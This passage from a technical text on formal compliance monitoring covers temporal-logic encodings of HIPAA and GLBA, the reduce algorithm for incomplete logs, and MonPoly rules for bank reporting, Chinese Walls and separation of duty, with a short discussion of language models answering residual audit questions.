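| Blood test results to the patient's doctor, for treatment | Yes | Yes, no notes involved | Yes |
| Psychotherapy notes to the patient's doctor, for treatment, without authorization | Yes | No | No |
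| Psychotherapy notes to the hospital's lawyer, to defend a suit by the patient | Yes, own operations | Yes, by the exception | Yes |
| Blood test results to a newspaper, without authorization | No | Yes, no notes involved | No |

The HIPAA formalization allows a disclosure only if a positive norm permits it, while the GLBA formalization allows any disclosure unless a negative norm forbids it. The HIPAA formalization has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. The GLBA formalization has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no explicit permissions.

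This difference matters when a log is incomplete. If a hospital's log omits the purpose of a disclosure, the permissions that depend on purpose cannot hold, and a monitor may report a lawful disclosure as a violation. If a bank's log does not identify the contents of a message as personal data, the monitor does not apply GLBA's restrictions on disclosure and misses any breach. The defaults also affect how much the monitor can report about a violation. It can name the prohibition that a hospital broke, but when a disclosure has no permission, it can report only that none of the 58 permissions held.

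### Roles, types of data and purposes

The statutes refer to psychiatrists, psychotherapy notes and treatment, while a log may contain only user accounts, file names and free text. PrivacyLFP organizes the legal terms into three hierarchies, but someone still has to connect those terms to the log's contents.

**Roles.** A psychiatrist is a kind of health care provider, so a rule about providers also covers psychiatrists. People can hold several roles at once, but they act in at most one at a time. For example, a doctor who sits on an oversight board may receive a record in either capacity, and the law may treat the two cases differently. The distinction between holding a role and acting in it also matters under GLBA, because a bank owes a yearly notice to every customer, including those who have not dealt with the bank for months.

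**Types of data.** Psychotherapy notes are a kind of protected health information, so restrictions on that information apply to the notes unless the law makes an exception. The logic also includes rules for inferring one type of data from others. For example, the formulas treat a message that gives a person's street, city and state as containing the postal code, since it can be inferred from them.

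Many HIPAA permissions depend on the purpose of a message, such as treatment, which includes giving a blood test. The 2006 logic could not express purposes, so DeYoung and colleagues made the purpose part of each message, alongside the data.

A log entry for a disclosure would need at least the sender, the recipient, the patient, the type of data, the purpose and each party's role. DeYoung and colleagues did not try to extract these facts from raw messages. They relied on people to classify a message's contents and to judge conditions that depend on someone's beliefs, such as a suspicion that a patient died because of a crime.

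### Opt-outs and yearly notices

Before a bank gives a customer's data to a company outside its corporate group, GLBA §6802(b)(1) requires it to tell the customer and offer a chance to refuse. DeYoung and colleagues express this with SINCE. In simplified form, where "disclose" means giving personal data to an outside company, the rule is

```
ALWAYS FORALL bank, company, person.
  disclose(bank, company, person) IMPLIES
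  ((NOT opt_out(person, bank, company))
    SINCE[c,∞) notice(bank, person, company))
```

The interval [c,∞) means at least c days earlier. The customer needs time to respond, but the clause gives no number of days, so whoever writes the formula has to choose c.

Suppose c is 30 and the bank sends the notice on day 0. A disclosure on day 10 is a violation because it comes too soon. A disclosure on day 40 is lawful if the customer has not opted out. If the customer opts out on day 50, disclosures after that are violations. But under the formula, if the bank sends a new notice on day 60 and the customer does not reply, disclosures become lawful again on day 90. The clause does not mention repeated notices, so an auditor should ask a lawyer whether a bank can override an opt-out in this way.

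GLBA §6803(a) requires a bank to send each customer a privacy notice when the relationship begins and at least once a year while it lasts. The yearly part can take this form:

```
ALWAYS FORALL bank, person.
  ((NOT end_customer(person, bank)) SINCE begin_customer(person, bank))
  IMPLIES
  EVENTUALLY[0,365] (notice(bank, person) OR end_customer(person, bank))
```

The SINCE part is true for anyone who is currently a customer. From each time point in the relationship, the next notice or the end of the relationship must come within 365 days. DeYoung and colleagues instead wrote the duty as a requirement that runs from when the person becomes a customer until the relationship ends. A customer relationship has no maximum length, so their version needs a future operator without an upper time limit, which MonPoly does not accept. The version above avoids this by using the past operator SINCE to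 determine whether the person is a customer.

HIPAA has fewer rules of this kind. A covered entity must answer a patient's request for access to records within a fixed period, typically 30 days. This rule has the same form as the deletion rule for Alice's address. A hospital that lists an unconscious patient in its directory must offer the patient a chance to opt out once that becomes "practicable", but HIPAA sets no fixed period for this.

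PrivacyLFP can also express one GLBA clause that refers back to the Act's own definition of a lawful disclosure. It does this with a fixed-point operator, the "FP" in its name.

### How much checking would remain for people

DeYoung and colleagues estimated that an organization could enforce 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses with little or no audit effort per disclosure. Each norm and each exception counts as one clause.

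They reached these figures by analyzing their own formulas. Every clause except one depends on classifying the contents of messages, so a program could decide very little without preparation. They therefore assumed the organization would prepare in two ways.

One way to reduce manual review was to standardize documents. If a bank's lawyers write a single yearly notice and confirm that it meets the law, nobody has to examine the copy sent to each customer. The other was to design work processes so that some conditions always hold. For example, if a hospital's information desk can see only directory information and answers only directory requests, every disclosure from that desk has the right purpose.

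With this preparation, they estimated that 8 GLBA clauses and 17 HIPAA clauses would need no effort per disclosure. They then judged which of the other clauses would need experts and which a trained person without legal or medical expertise could check quickly, for example by deciding whether a bank sent a message to prevent fraud.

| Effort per disclosure | GLBA clauses | HIPAA clauses |
|---|---|---|
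| None | 8 | 17 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 4 | 30 |
| Significant, by an expert | 3 | 37 |
| Total | 15 | 84 |

The larger headline figures thus depend on a good deal of human work. Only a fifth of the HIPAA clauses need no human effort. Even a small check adds up if a hospital has to repeat it for thousands of disclosures a day.

DeYoung and colleagues called these results preliminary. They did not time any auditors or test the classification on hospital or bank records. The estimate also leaves out the work of preparation and does not measure whether the formulas give the right legal answer.

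A share of clauses also does not translate into an equal share of disclosures. A disclosure needs to satisfy only one permission, so a hospital whose disclosures are mostly routine might rarely need the difficult ones. But every disclosure must satisfy all the negative norms. One of these requires a covered entity to make reasonable efforts to disclose no more than the purpose needs, and its formula depends on the sender's belief. Disclosures to a provider for treatment are exempt, but disclosures to an insurer for payment are not, so this clause alone could require judgment about a large part of a hospital's disclosures.

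### Other encodings of HIPAA

A group at Stanford instead used Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. Ho and Sundaram (2008) report in *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor* that the work began with a request from Vanderbilt hospital for an easily maintained way to check whether messages on its patient portal were legal under HIPAA.

Their program represents each message by seven fields: the recipient, the sender, the person it concerns, the type of information, the purpose, any request it answers, and any consent to it. It then searches the encoded clauses for one that permits the message. Ho and Sundaram also ran a script that tried every combination of field values, and found that many messages they had not expected to be lawful passed under the clause on a covered entity's own operations.

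Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram extended this work in *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System* (2009) and tried it in a prototype of a hospital's web portal. They covered sections 164.502, 164.506 and 164.510. In the code that DeYoung and colleagues reproduce, the section on authorizations is a placeholder that always returns true, so the program does not check whether a patient authorized the release of psychotherapy notes.

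The Prolog rules are easier to read than temporal formulas and can check a message before it goes out. But like Rego rules, they need another program or person to supply the history, here through fields such as consent. DeYoung and colleagues also note that the language lacks the temporal operators needed to express future duties, such as answering a patient's request within 30 days.

Maxwell and Antón (2010), in *A Refined Production Rule Model for Aiding in Regulatory Compliance*, also used Prolog, but their aim was to let software engineers query the law while designing medical record systems. They encoded nearly all of the Privacy Rule's main part, including its procedural duties and its rules on disclosure. Encoding the 37 printed pages of text took about 294 hours and produced 2,258 Prolog rules.

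Maxwell and Antón found more obligations than permissions, but the permissions carried more conditions. They concluded that it is simpler to determine what an organization *must* do under the law than what it *may* do. This matters for auditing because most of the norms in the HIPAA formalization by DeYoung and colleagues are permissions. Maxwell and Antón also counted 594 cross-references within the text and 88 to other laws and regulations, any of which could add conditions to a clause. They had not yet measured the accuracy of their rules, but planned to compare the answers with those of legal experts.

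None of these publications reports use in a working hospital. Despite Vanderbilt's request, Ho and Sundaram tested their program on a hospital they simulated in Prolog, and Lam and colleagues describe their portal as a prototype. *Declarative Privacy Policy* describes a later project by Lam, Mitchell and colleagues, which used a "representative hospital model" and another prototype for sharing encrypted health records. *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies* (2022) drew on the Stanford encoding to answer patients' questions, such as whether a hospital can sell their health information, rather than to check a hospital's conduct.

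The work that followed PrivacyLFP came closer to an audit. Datta and colleagues describe a program that checks logs against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule and leaves conditions it cannot decide to be resolved by later data or human auditors. They report that it can handle logs of realistic size, but they tested it on simulated logs. Those tests indicate how fast the program runs, but not how often a real hospital's records would contain the roles, purposes and authorizations needed to evaluate the formulas.

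## Facts the log cannot settle: judgement, belief and missing records

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents reduce, an algorithm designed for logs that lack some of the facts a rule depends on. It evaluates as much of the rule's formula as it can from the log and returns the rest, called the residual policy, for a person to decide or to be checked against a later log. Datta and colleagues describe a program that uses reduce to audit against the HIPAA Privacy Rule.

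### Objective and subjective predicates

A program can use logs and other databases to decide objective predicates, such as whether a hospital sent a message or whether the recipient was a doctor that day. Subjective predicates need human input.

Under HIPAA §164.512(f)(4), a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it "has a suspicion that such death may have resulted from criminal conduct". This condition is a subjective predicate about belief. Datta and colleagues point out that without it, the clause would let a hospital give the police the health information of anyone who had died. A log can show the death and the disclosure, but usually not what the hospital suspected.

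Another example is a policy used by Garg and colleagues, which requires a records department to answer a patient's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. A program can check the 30-day limit, but someone who knows the department has to judge when an answer first became feasible.

Record keeping can turn a subjective predicate into an objective one. For example, whether a free-text message contains a patient's medical record is subjective. If senders attach machine-readable tags naming the patient and the type of data, a program can check the tags instead, though its answer can be wrong if a sender attaches the wrong tag.

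### True, false and unknown

MonPoly treats an event missing from the log as one that did not happen. Garg and colleagues instead label each atom true, false or unknown. An atom is a predicate applied to particular people, data and times, such as "Bob sent Alice message M on day 11".

We can sometimes tell whether a formula is true or false even when one of its atoms is unknown. An AND is false if either side is false, and an OR is true if either side is true, whatever the other side is. For example, if a rule allows a disclosure that is either for treatment or has the patient's consent, an auditor who finds consent in the log doesn't need to establish the purpose.

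Garg and colleagues list four ways in which a log can be incomplete:

| Type of gap | What the log lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Human judgments | Whether the hospital suspected a crime |
| Future | Events after the log ends | Whether the hospital will answer a request in time |
| Spatial | Facts in another system | Who held the role of doctor |
| Past | Earlier time points | A consent that arrived while logging was down |

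The algorithm treats all four the same way, by leaving the atom unknown.

### How reduce works

Before the algorithm starts, a translation replaces the temporal operators with explicit times. For instance, ONCE consent(p, marketing) becomes "there is a time point, now or earlier, at which p consented". The algorithm then works through the formula:

1. It replaces each true atom with TRUE and each false atom with FALSE, and leaves unknown atoms as they are.
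2. For AND and OR, it reduces both sides.
3. For FORALL, it looks up every value in the log to which the rule applies, makes a copy of the rule for each, reduces the copies and joins them with AND. It also keeps the original rule for any values that turn up later.
4. For EXISTS, it does the same but joins the copies with OR.

Simple rewriting then removes parts of the formula that no longer affect its truth value. For example, TRUE AND φ becomes φ. When the log grows or a person answers a question, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy.

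Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a patient called Alice, who is not the bank customer of the earlier example. In the notation used so far, the policy on requests is

```
ALWAYS FORALL p, d.
  request(p, d) IMPLIES
  ((NOT feasible(p, d)) UNTIL[0,30]
    EXISTS q, m. (role(q, records) AND send(q, p, m)
                  AND contains(m, p, d)))
```

The UNTIL part requires that an answer is given within 30 days and that no answer was feasible at any earlier time point since the request. The predicates "feasible" and "contains" are subjective.

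At the first audit, the log has time points on days 1, 3 and 7. Its only event is Alice's request for her medical record on day 3. The algorithm finds this request and makes a copy of the duty for it, due by day 33. It can settle nothing else, so the residual policy consists of this duty and the original rule for all other requests.

By the second audit, the log also shows that Bob, who works in the records department, sent Alice a message M on day 11. His role, the sending and the date are objective, and all three meet the policy. The duty to Alice is now

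```
(contains(M, alice, record)
 AND NOT feasible(alice, record) on day 3
 AND NOT feasible(alice, record) on day 7)
OR another answer by day 33 that meets the policy
```

The residual policy also covers any time points between days 3 and 11 that a later log might add. For now, a human auditor has to decide whether the message contained Alice's medical record, whether it was feasible to answer her on day 3, and whether it was feasible on day 7.

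If the message contained the record and no earlier answer was feasible, the hospital met its duty. If the message contained something else, the hospital could still comply by sending another answer by day 33, as long as no earlier answer was feasible. If an answer was feasible on day 7, a later message does not excuse the delay.

The algorithm produces questions about days 3 and 7 because the log has time points on those days. It would produce none about day 5, even if the department had been idle then. A busy hospital's log might have thousands of time points between the request and the answer, and each would need its own judgement about feasibility. In practice an auditor would ask for the first date on which the department could have answered, and use it to settle all the questions.

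### What the algorithm guarantees

Garg and colleagues prove three properties:

- **Termination:** every run ends.
- **Correctness:** however the log is later completed, the residual policy is true exactly when the original policy is true, and false exactly when the original is false.
- **Minimality:** the residual policy contains only atoms from the original policy that the log leaves unknown.

Correctness lets the auditor work from the residual policy alone, and minimality means nobody has to answer a question that can be settled from the log.

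A rule about all messages covers infinitely many possible texts, and an algorithm that tried each one would never finish. Every quantifier (FORALL or EXISTS) must therefore have a guard, a condition that selects the relevant values. The guard must be objective, and a program must be able to list the finitely many values that satisfy it. In the policy above, request(p, d) is the guard of the FORALL, and the log contains finitely many requests.

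A quick check of the formula, called mode analysis, establishes this before any audit. The policy's author states which fields of a predicate a program can compute from which others. For example, a program can read a message's tags, but it cannot list every possible message that might carry a given tag. The guard "p sent m, and m has tag t" passes because the log supplies the messages and a program can read the tags from each message. The guard would fail if its second half referred to a different message that the log did not supply.

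Of the 84 HIPAA clauses on disclosure, 81 meet the restriction. The other three contain quantifiers with subjective guards, but everything under those quantifiers is also subjective, so Garg and colleagues treat each quantified part as a single question for a person to answer.

### How much of HIPAA a log can settle

The HIPAA formalization contains 881 atoms, of which 578, about two thirds, are subjective as the law is written. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest preparation, such as standard message formats, would let a program decide 402 of these. That would leave 176 for people. With this preparation, the clauses divide as follows:

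| Share of a clause's atoms that reduce could settle | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Without the preparation, only one clause has no subjective atoms. The rule that a hospital needs authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes has 41 atoms, 37 of them subjective as written. Preparation could make all 37 objective, so the rule is one of the 17. The clause on suspicious deaths has six atoms, three of them subjective. Preparation would make one of those three objective and leave the other two for a person to judge.

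DeYoung and colleagues also found 17 HIPAA clauses that would need no human effort per disclosure. The match only weakly confirms the count, since both estimates come from the same formulas and assume similar preparation.

Even when the log settles 80% of a clause's atoms, the outcome may depend entirely on those that remain. The percentages also assume that the log holds every objective fact, so they would be lower for a hospital that does not record roles. As with the estimate by DeYoung and colleagues, they are shares of clauses, not of disclosures, and Garg and colleagues had no real data on how often each clause comes up.

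### A faster version for live monitoring

Garg and colleagues intended the *reduce* algorithm for audits after the fact. The implementation in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), a later version of the work, speeds it up with database indexes, but the algorithm still searches the stored log again whenever a rule refers to the past.

*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) presents précis, a monitor that combines searching the log with the approach MonPoly uses. It keeps running tables for the parts of a formula that allow them and searches the log for the rest. It has to search when a program can list the relevant values only after a later event has supplied one of them.

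On selected HIPAA clauses, précis ran 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a version without the tables, which worked much like reduce. On GLBA clauses, it ran only 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. This is consistent with the fact that précis could build tables for seven of the eight past-time formulas in the HIPAA clauses, but for only four of the nine in the GLBA clauses.

Memory use peaked at 2.2 gigabytes, for a log of 13,000 entries and rules that could refer to events from any time in the past. Chowdhury and colleagues call this reasonable, but it is about 170 kilobytes per entry, and a large hospital could produce 13,000 entries in days. Rules that cover only a fixed period need less memory, because memory use stops growing once the log spans more than that period. All the logs were synthetic, with randomly generated lawful and unlawful actions.

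Although précis is faster than reduce, it assumes complete information about every time point it reads, so it cannot leave a suspicion or a missing role as unknown. Someone would have to supply those facts first.

### Logs with gaps and logs that disagree

Missing entries can make an ordinary monitor miss a violation or report one that did not happen. If the bank's logging failed on day 5 and Alice's withdrawal of consent was not recorded, MonPoly would find a consent and no withdrawal, and would pass the sharing on day 8. If logging instead failed from day 11 to day 23, MonPoly would flag a late filing for Alice's $12,000 deposit, although the bank might have filed an earlier report during the gap.

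A three-valued monitor returns "unknown" in both cases, as long as the auditor knows when logging was down. The residual policy then shows which evidence is missing. In the second case, the open question is whether the bank reported transaction t1 between days 11 and 21, which the receiving authority's records could answer. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives a similar example for a simpler logic. On one trace, a standard monitor wrongly evaluated one formula as true and another as false, while a three-valued monitor left both undecided.

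Delayed messages can partly or completely fill some gaps in a log. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) defines three-valued verdicts for this case. A monitor can then issue a verdict as soon as it has enough facts, and later messages will not overturn it.

Two logs may also contradict each other. The agent's log might record that it shared Alice's data on day 8, while the marketing system has no record of receiving them. Basin and colleagues extended their MFOTL monitor to incomplete and disagreeing logs, also using a third truth value. Their policy language lets rule writers specify how to treat missing or contradictory entries. A cautious bank could count a disclosure as a violation if either log records it, or send every disagreement to an investigator.

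The guarantees for reduce assume that a later log may make an unknown atom true or false but never changes a known value, so they do not cover contradictions. If a second log contradicts the first, or a person changes an earlier answer, the auditor has to mark the disputed fact as unknown and start again from the original policy.

### A duty to report suspicious deposits

Suppose the bank must also report any deposit it finds suspicious, whatever the amount, within 30 days. This invented rule adds a subjective predicate, suspicious(t), and a separate event for the report:

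```
ALWAYS FORALL p, t, a.
  deposit(p, t, a) IMPLIES
  ((NOT suspicious(t)) OR EVENTUALLY[0,30] report_suspicion(t))
```

Alice made her deposit on day 6, and the log shows no report of suspicion by day 36. The report on day 24 does not count, because the bank filed it under the rule on large cash deposits. If the log is complete, the residual policy for her deposit is NOT suspicious(t1), so whether the bank broke the rule depends only on whether the deposit was suspicious.

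For a whole bank, the result is much less useful. If the bank takes 1,000 deposits in a day and reports three as suspicious, the residual policy contains 997 questions, one for each unreported deposit. The HIPAA clause on suspicious deaths is easier to audit because the auditor has to ask only about disclosures to the police, which are objective events. The bank's duty to report arises from suspicion itself, so the log does little to narrow the search.

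The formula also asks only whether the deposit was suspicious on the day it was made. A bank may become suspicious later. The natural way to cover this is

```
ALWAYS FORALL t. suspicious(t) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] report_suspicion(t)
```

Reduce cannot accept this formula because its guard is subjective, and no program can list the deposits that somebody found suspicious. The guard could instead cover all past deposits, but Reduce would then repeat the question about each deposit at every later time point. Even in Alice's short log, that makes five questions about one deposit.

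A better solution is to require staff to log an event flag(t) whenever they judge a deposit suspicious. The guard then becomes objective, and a monitor can check the deadline without human help. But a bank that never flagged anything would pass, so an auditor would still need to review a sample of unflagged deposits.

### Asking a language model instead

A language model could answer far more of these questions than human auditors can. The algorithm would use its answers as it uses a person's, to set unknown atoms to true or false. But the proof of correctness assumes that the answers are right, so a wrong answer can produce a wrong verdict.

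Residual questions are much narrower than the whole-log searches in which Alamdari and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, so that loss is weak evidence of how accurately a model would answer them. Reduce has already found the events and compared the dates, so the model would only have to decide, for example, whether message M contains Alice's medical record. It could quote the relevant passage, and a person could check that in seconds.

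Feasibility is harder, because it may depend on staffing or on a file in another building, and a model that has only the log would have to guess. Belief is a different problem, because the HIPAA clause depends on whether the hospital suspected a crime at the time of the disclosure. A model that reads the patient's file later can judge whether the death looks suspicious, but this does not show what the hospital believed. If an AI agent sends such records, the hospital could require it to cite a dated note in which staff recorded the suspicion. A program could then check that the note exists and predates the disclosure.

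High agreement with experts would not by itself justify relying on a model. Suppose experts consider five of the bank's 1,000 daily deposits suspicious. A model that always answered "not suspicious" would agree with them 99.5% of the time and miss every suspicious deposit. A model that correctly classified 98% of the suspicious deposits and 98% of the others would agree with them less often, but it would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about 20 others. A useful test would report missed cases and false alarms separately for each predicate, and would compare the model with several experts, since lawyers also disagree with each other.

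If the model wrongly flags a deposit, a person will review it and find the mistake, but if it wrongly clears one, the question is removed from the residual policy and nobody looks again. A bank could therefore use the model only to decide which deposits people review first, leaving the atoms unknown until a person confirms them, or let it clear deposits and have people recheck a random sample of those.

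Datta and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating a limited budget for human audits of subjective conditions. It models auditing as a repeated game against people who may break the rules, and uses the losses from each round to adjust how often auditors inspect each type of case. A bank could use the same method to decide which of a model's answers to recheck.

Reduce can also check an action before it happens. Datta and colleagues suggest adding the planned action to a copy of the log and running the algorithm on the result. The action is lawful under the formulas if the policy comes out true, and unlawful if it comes out false. Otherwise, the residual policy lists what someone must establish first. Software around an AI agent could then hold a disclosure and send the open questions to a member of staff.

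## Bank reporting rules and internal controls

A rule on reporting large cash deposits depends on amounts, dates and transaction numbers, which banks already record. A company's internal controls, the rules it sets for itself to prevent fraud and mistakes, can be just as concrete. Except for rules that depend on suspicion, both kinds leave fewer questions for people to decide than HIPAA does. But many of these rules limit a total or a count, and plain MFOTL cannot express such limits in general.

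In 2005, Giblin and colleagues at IBM presented REALM (Regulations Expressed as Logical Models), an early attempt to formalize regulations. In 2006, they worked on turning regulations into rules for monitoring events. Samuel Müller and Birgit Pfitzmann, who had worked on REALM, then developed the 2008 monitoring algorithm with Basin and Klaedtke. *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, 2010) applied that approach to security policies and compliance requirements. Its legal sources include the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

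### Reporting and authorizing transactions

*Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, a set of slides by Basin from the same year, gives three illustrative rules in the style of these laws. The rules do not follow the legal text clause by clause. One requires a bank to report every transaction above a threshold within five days. It has the same form as the reporting rule for Alice's deposit, with a different deadline.

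Another requires an employee to authorize each large transaction between 2 and 20 days before the bank carries it out. With th for the threshold, c for the customer and e for the employee, the formula is

```
ALWAYS FORALL c, t, a.
  (trans(c, t, a) AND a > th) IMPLIES ONCE[2,20] EXISTS e. auth(e, t)
```

Authorization by any employee satisfies this formula, even if that employee entered the transaction. The trans event does not record who entered the transaction, so a monitor could not detect self-authorization unless the log were changed to include that information.

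The last of the three covers customers with a recent suspicious transaction. If the bank has reported one of a customer's transactions from the past 30 days, it must report the customer's new transactions within two days:

```
ALWAYS FORALL c, t, a.
  (trans(c, t, a) AND
   ONCE[0,30] EXISTS u, b. (trans(c, u, b) AND EVENTUALLY[0,5] report(u)))
  IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,2] report(t)
```

The formula treats a report as the sign that a transaction was suspicious, so nobody has to judge that transaction again. But the signature has only one kind of report, so the formula can't distinguish routine reports from reports of suspicion. If the bank files a routine report on Alice's $12,000 deposit, the formula requires it to report every transaction she makes for the next 30 days, including a $20 withdrawal.

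The formula also allows u and t to be the same transaction. A bank that reports a large deposit on the fourth day meets the five-day rule, but under this formula the deposit counts as its own suspicious predecessor, which makes the report two days late. Adding a separate event for reports of suspicion and requiring u and t to differ would fix both problems. An auditor could find such errors by running each formula on a short log with a known answer.

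Basin reports tests of a transaction policy using a Java prototype and synthetic events. With about 110 events in the formula's time window, the monitor took an average of 2.2 milliseconds to process each new time point. With about 550 events, it took 7.6 milliseconds. The average number of stored data elements rose from 140 to 1,994, a roughly 14-fold increase for five times as many events. These logs are small by a bank's standards. The monitor also handled past operators more efficiently than future ones.

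### Chinese Walls

A Chinese Wall policy keeps an adviser who has seen one client's files away from the files of that client's competitors. The adviser may start with any client, but the choice rules out that client's rivals. Klaedtke, in *Monitoring Security Policies*, formalizes it as follows, with slightly different variable names:

```
ALWAYS FORALL s, o, d, e.
  (access(s, o) AND dataset(o, d) AND
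   EXISTS q. ((ONCE[0,3] access(s, q)) AND dataset(q, e)))
  IMPLIES NOT conflict(d, e)
```

Suppose a person s opens a file o that belongs to client d. If s also opened a file q of client e within the last three time units, then d and e must not be competitors. Without the interval [0,3], this restriction would apply to every file s had previously opened.

A conflict between two clients lasts for some time, like a customer relationship under GLBA. Klaedtke handles lasting facts with the same SINCE pattern, so conflict(d, e) would abbreviate

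```
(NOT conflict_end(d, e)) SINCE conflict_start(d, e)
```

If the log begins in January and the firm recorded a conflict the previous March, the log has no start event for that conflict, so the monitor detects no conflict and passes every access. To prevent this, the auditor has to add the conflicts already in force to the beginning of the trace.

Because dataset(q, e) is outside the ONCE, the monitor checks which client the earlier file belongs to now. If the firm has since removed the file from the client's dataset, the adviser's earlier access no longer counts. With ONCE[0,3] (access(s, q) AND dataset(q, e)), the monitor would instead use the file's classification from the day the adviser opened it.

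### Separation of duty

Separation of duty requires more than one person to take part in a critical process, so that nobody can commit fraud or make a serious mistake alone. For payments, a simple version is that nobody may approve a payment that they requested:

```
ALWAYS FORALL u, t. approve(u, t) IMPLIES NOT ONCE request(u, t)
```

Basin gives more general versions for systems that grant permissions through roles, such as clerk and manager. The company lists pairs of roles that exclude each other. A static rule forbids anyone to hold both roles. A dynamic rule lets people hold both but not use both in one session, meaning the period between logging in and logging out:

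```
ALWAYS FORALL r, q. exclusive(r, q) IMPLIES
  NOT EXISTS s. (active(s, r) AND ((NOT end(s)) SINCE active(s, q)))
```

An object-based rule is looser still. It allows both roles in one session, as long as the user does not act on the same object through both.

Suppose Carol holds the roles of clerk, who requests payments, and manager, who approves them. She activates each role only when she needs it. The four rules treat her conduct differently:

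| What Carol does | Static | Dynamic | Object-based | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the clerk role | Violation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Requests payment 1 and approves payment 2 in one session | Violation | Violation | Passes | Passes |
| Requests and approves payment 1 in one session | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Requests payment 1, logs out, logs in again and approves it | Violation | Passes | Passes | Violation |

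In the last case, Carol evades the dynamic and object-based rules by logging out, because both formulas apply only to two actions in the same session s. The payment rule links actions by user and payment across sessions, so it catches her.

Companies often enforce separation of duty with access controls that block the second action. Klaedtke points out that these controls may be misconfigured or corrupted, which is a reason to check the logs as well.

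### Sums and counts

Alice could have avoided the simplified reporting rule by splitting her deposit. If she pays in $6,000 on the morning of day 6 (transaction t1) and another $6,000 that afternoon (transaction t2), neither deposit exceeds $10,000, so the original formula creates no duty to report.

Plain MFOTL can compare values but not add them. Even with addition, a formula with a fixed number of variables could not cover every way of splitting a sum. A formula that checks for two deposits totaling more than $10,000 would miss three deposits of $4,000, and one that checks for three would miss eleven deposits of $1,000.

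Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added operators for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums that work much like those in SQL. The monitor evaluates a formula to get a table, then groups the rows, for example by customer, and computes one result for each group.

Suppose the bank must treat all of a customer's cash deposits on one day as a single deposit. In MonPoly's notation, with timestamps in whole days, the reporting rule becomes

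```
ALWAYS FORALL p, s, d.
  ((s <- SUM a; p ONCE[0,0] deposit(p, t, a)) AND ts(d) AND s > 10000)
  IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] report_cash(p, d)
```

The expression before the first AND adds up the amounts a for each customer p and stores the result in s. The interval [0,0] limits the sum to the current day, and ts(d) sets d to that day's number. The report now names a customer and a day, because a report on t1 or t2 alone would not cover the combined deposit.

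After the morning deposit, Alice's sum is 6,000 and the bank has no duty to report. The afternoon deposit raises the sum to 12,000, so the bank must file report_cash(alice, 6) by day 21. If the bank files on day 24, the monitor reports a violation at the time point of the second deposit. The monitor repeats the violation at any later time point on day 6 because the sum is still above the threshold. The auditor should therefore remove duplicates.

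The transaction number t is essential, although the sum does not use its value. MFOTL works with sets, in which identical rows count once. Whether the monitor gets 12,000 depends on what makes the two deposits different:

| Data kept for each deposit | Rows for Alice | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and amount | (alice, 6000) | $6,000 |
| Customer, amount and day | (alice, 6000, 6) | $6,000 |
| Customer, amount and transaction number | (alice, 6000, t1), (alice, 6000, t2) | $12,000 |

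Basin and colleagues' formula for a withdrawal limit uses timestamps to tell withdrawals apart. With timestamps in days, it would count two equal withdrawals on the same day as one. They note that telling apart events with equal timestamps requires further information. The MonPoly example by Basin and colleagues uses the time point's number instead, which works as long as the equal withdrawals fall at different time points.

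A 24-hour window would wrongly combine a deposit on Monday afternoon with one on Tuesday morning, which the daily rule counts separately. If Alice's brother makes the second deposit on her behalf, the monitor can add it to hers only if the log records that he made it for her.

For counts, the use of sets can help. Suppose a company requires two people to approve each payment. If Carol approves the same payment twice, a count of approvers correctly gives one. But when a formula groups its results, an empty group produces no row at all, not a row with the value zero. A search for payments with a count below two would find those with one approver and miss those with none. The auditor should start from the payments and remove the ones with enough approvers:

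```
pay(t) AND NOT EXISTS c.
  ((c <- CNT u; t ONCE approve(u, t)) AND c >= 2)
```

Basin and colleagues compared their extension of MonPoly with PostgreSQL, a standard database, and STREAM, a system for querying streams of data. They wrote six fraud-detection policies and generated logs in which each user made an average of five withdrawals a day. The logs had 500 users, or 100 for the last policy. The running times in seconds for logs covering 2,000 days were:

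| Policy | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user withdraws at most $10,000 in 31 days | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| The same, but only while the user's limit is switched on | 28 | 50 | Over 3,600 |
| The same, but each user sets the limit | Failed | 101 | Over 3,600 |
| A user's largest withdrawal in a week is at most twice their 91-day average | Failed | 110 | 3,458 |
| Users make on average at most 150 withdrawals in 31 days | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
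| A user has at most five unusually large withdrawals in 31 days | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

For the first policy, MonPoly processed about 5 million withdrawals in 48 seconds on a desktop computer, or roughly 100,000 per second. For the last, it processed only about 2,500 per second, because it had to compare each withdrawal with the user's average. It used less than 50 megabytes of memory for every policy, however many days the log covered, while PostgreSQL used up to about 4 gigabytes.

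STREAM was usually faster than MonPoly but had trouble with policies that need more than a sliding time window. To check whether a user's limit was on, its query counted how often the user had switched it on and off, while MonPoly's formula used the SINCE operator. The database was slow because it could not use the order of events. An audit of a stored log runs only once, so even half an hour may be acceptable, but a live monitor would have to repeat the database query whenever new events arrived.

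### Why controls are easier than statutes

A company that writes its own control can choose the rule and the log fields together, whereas a legislature writes a statute without knowing what a particular company's log contains. The company can add a field if its payment log does not record who requested each payment, and it can replace a vague rule with a more exact one.

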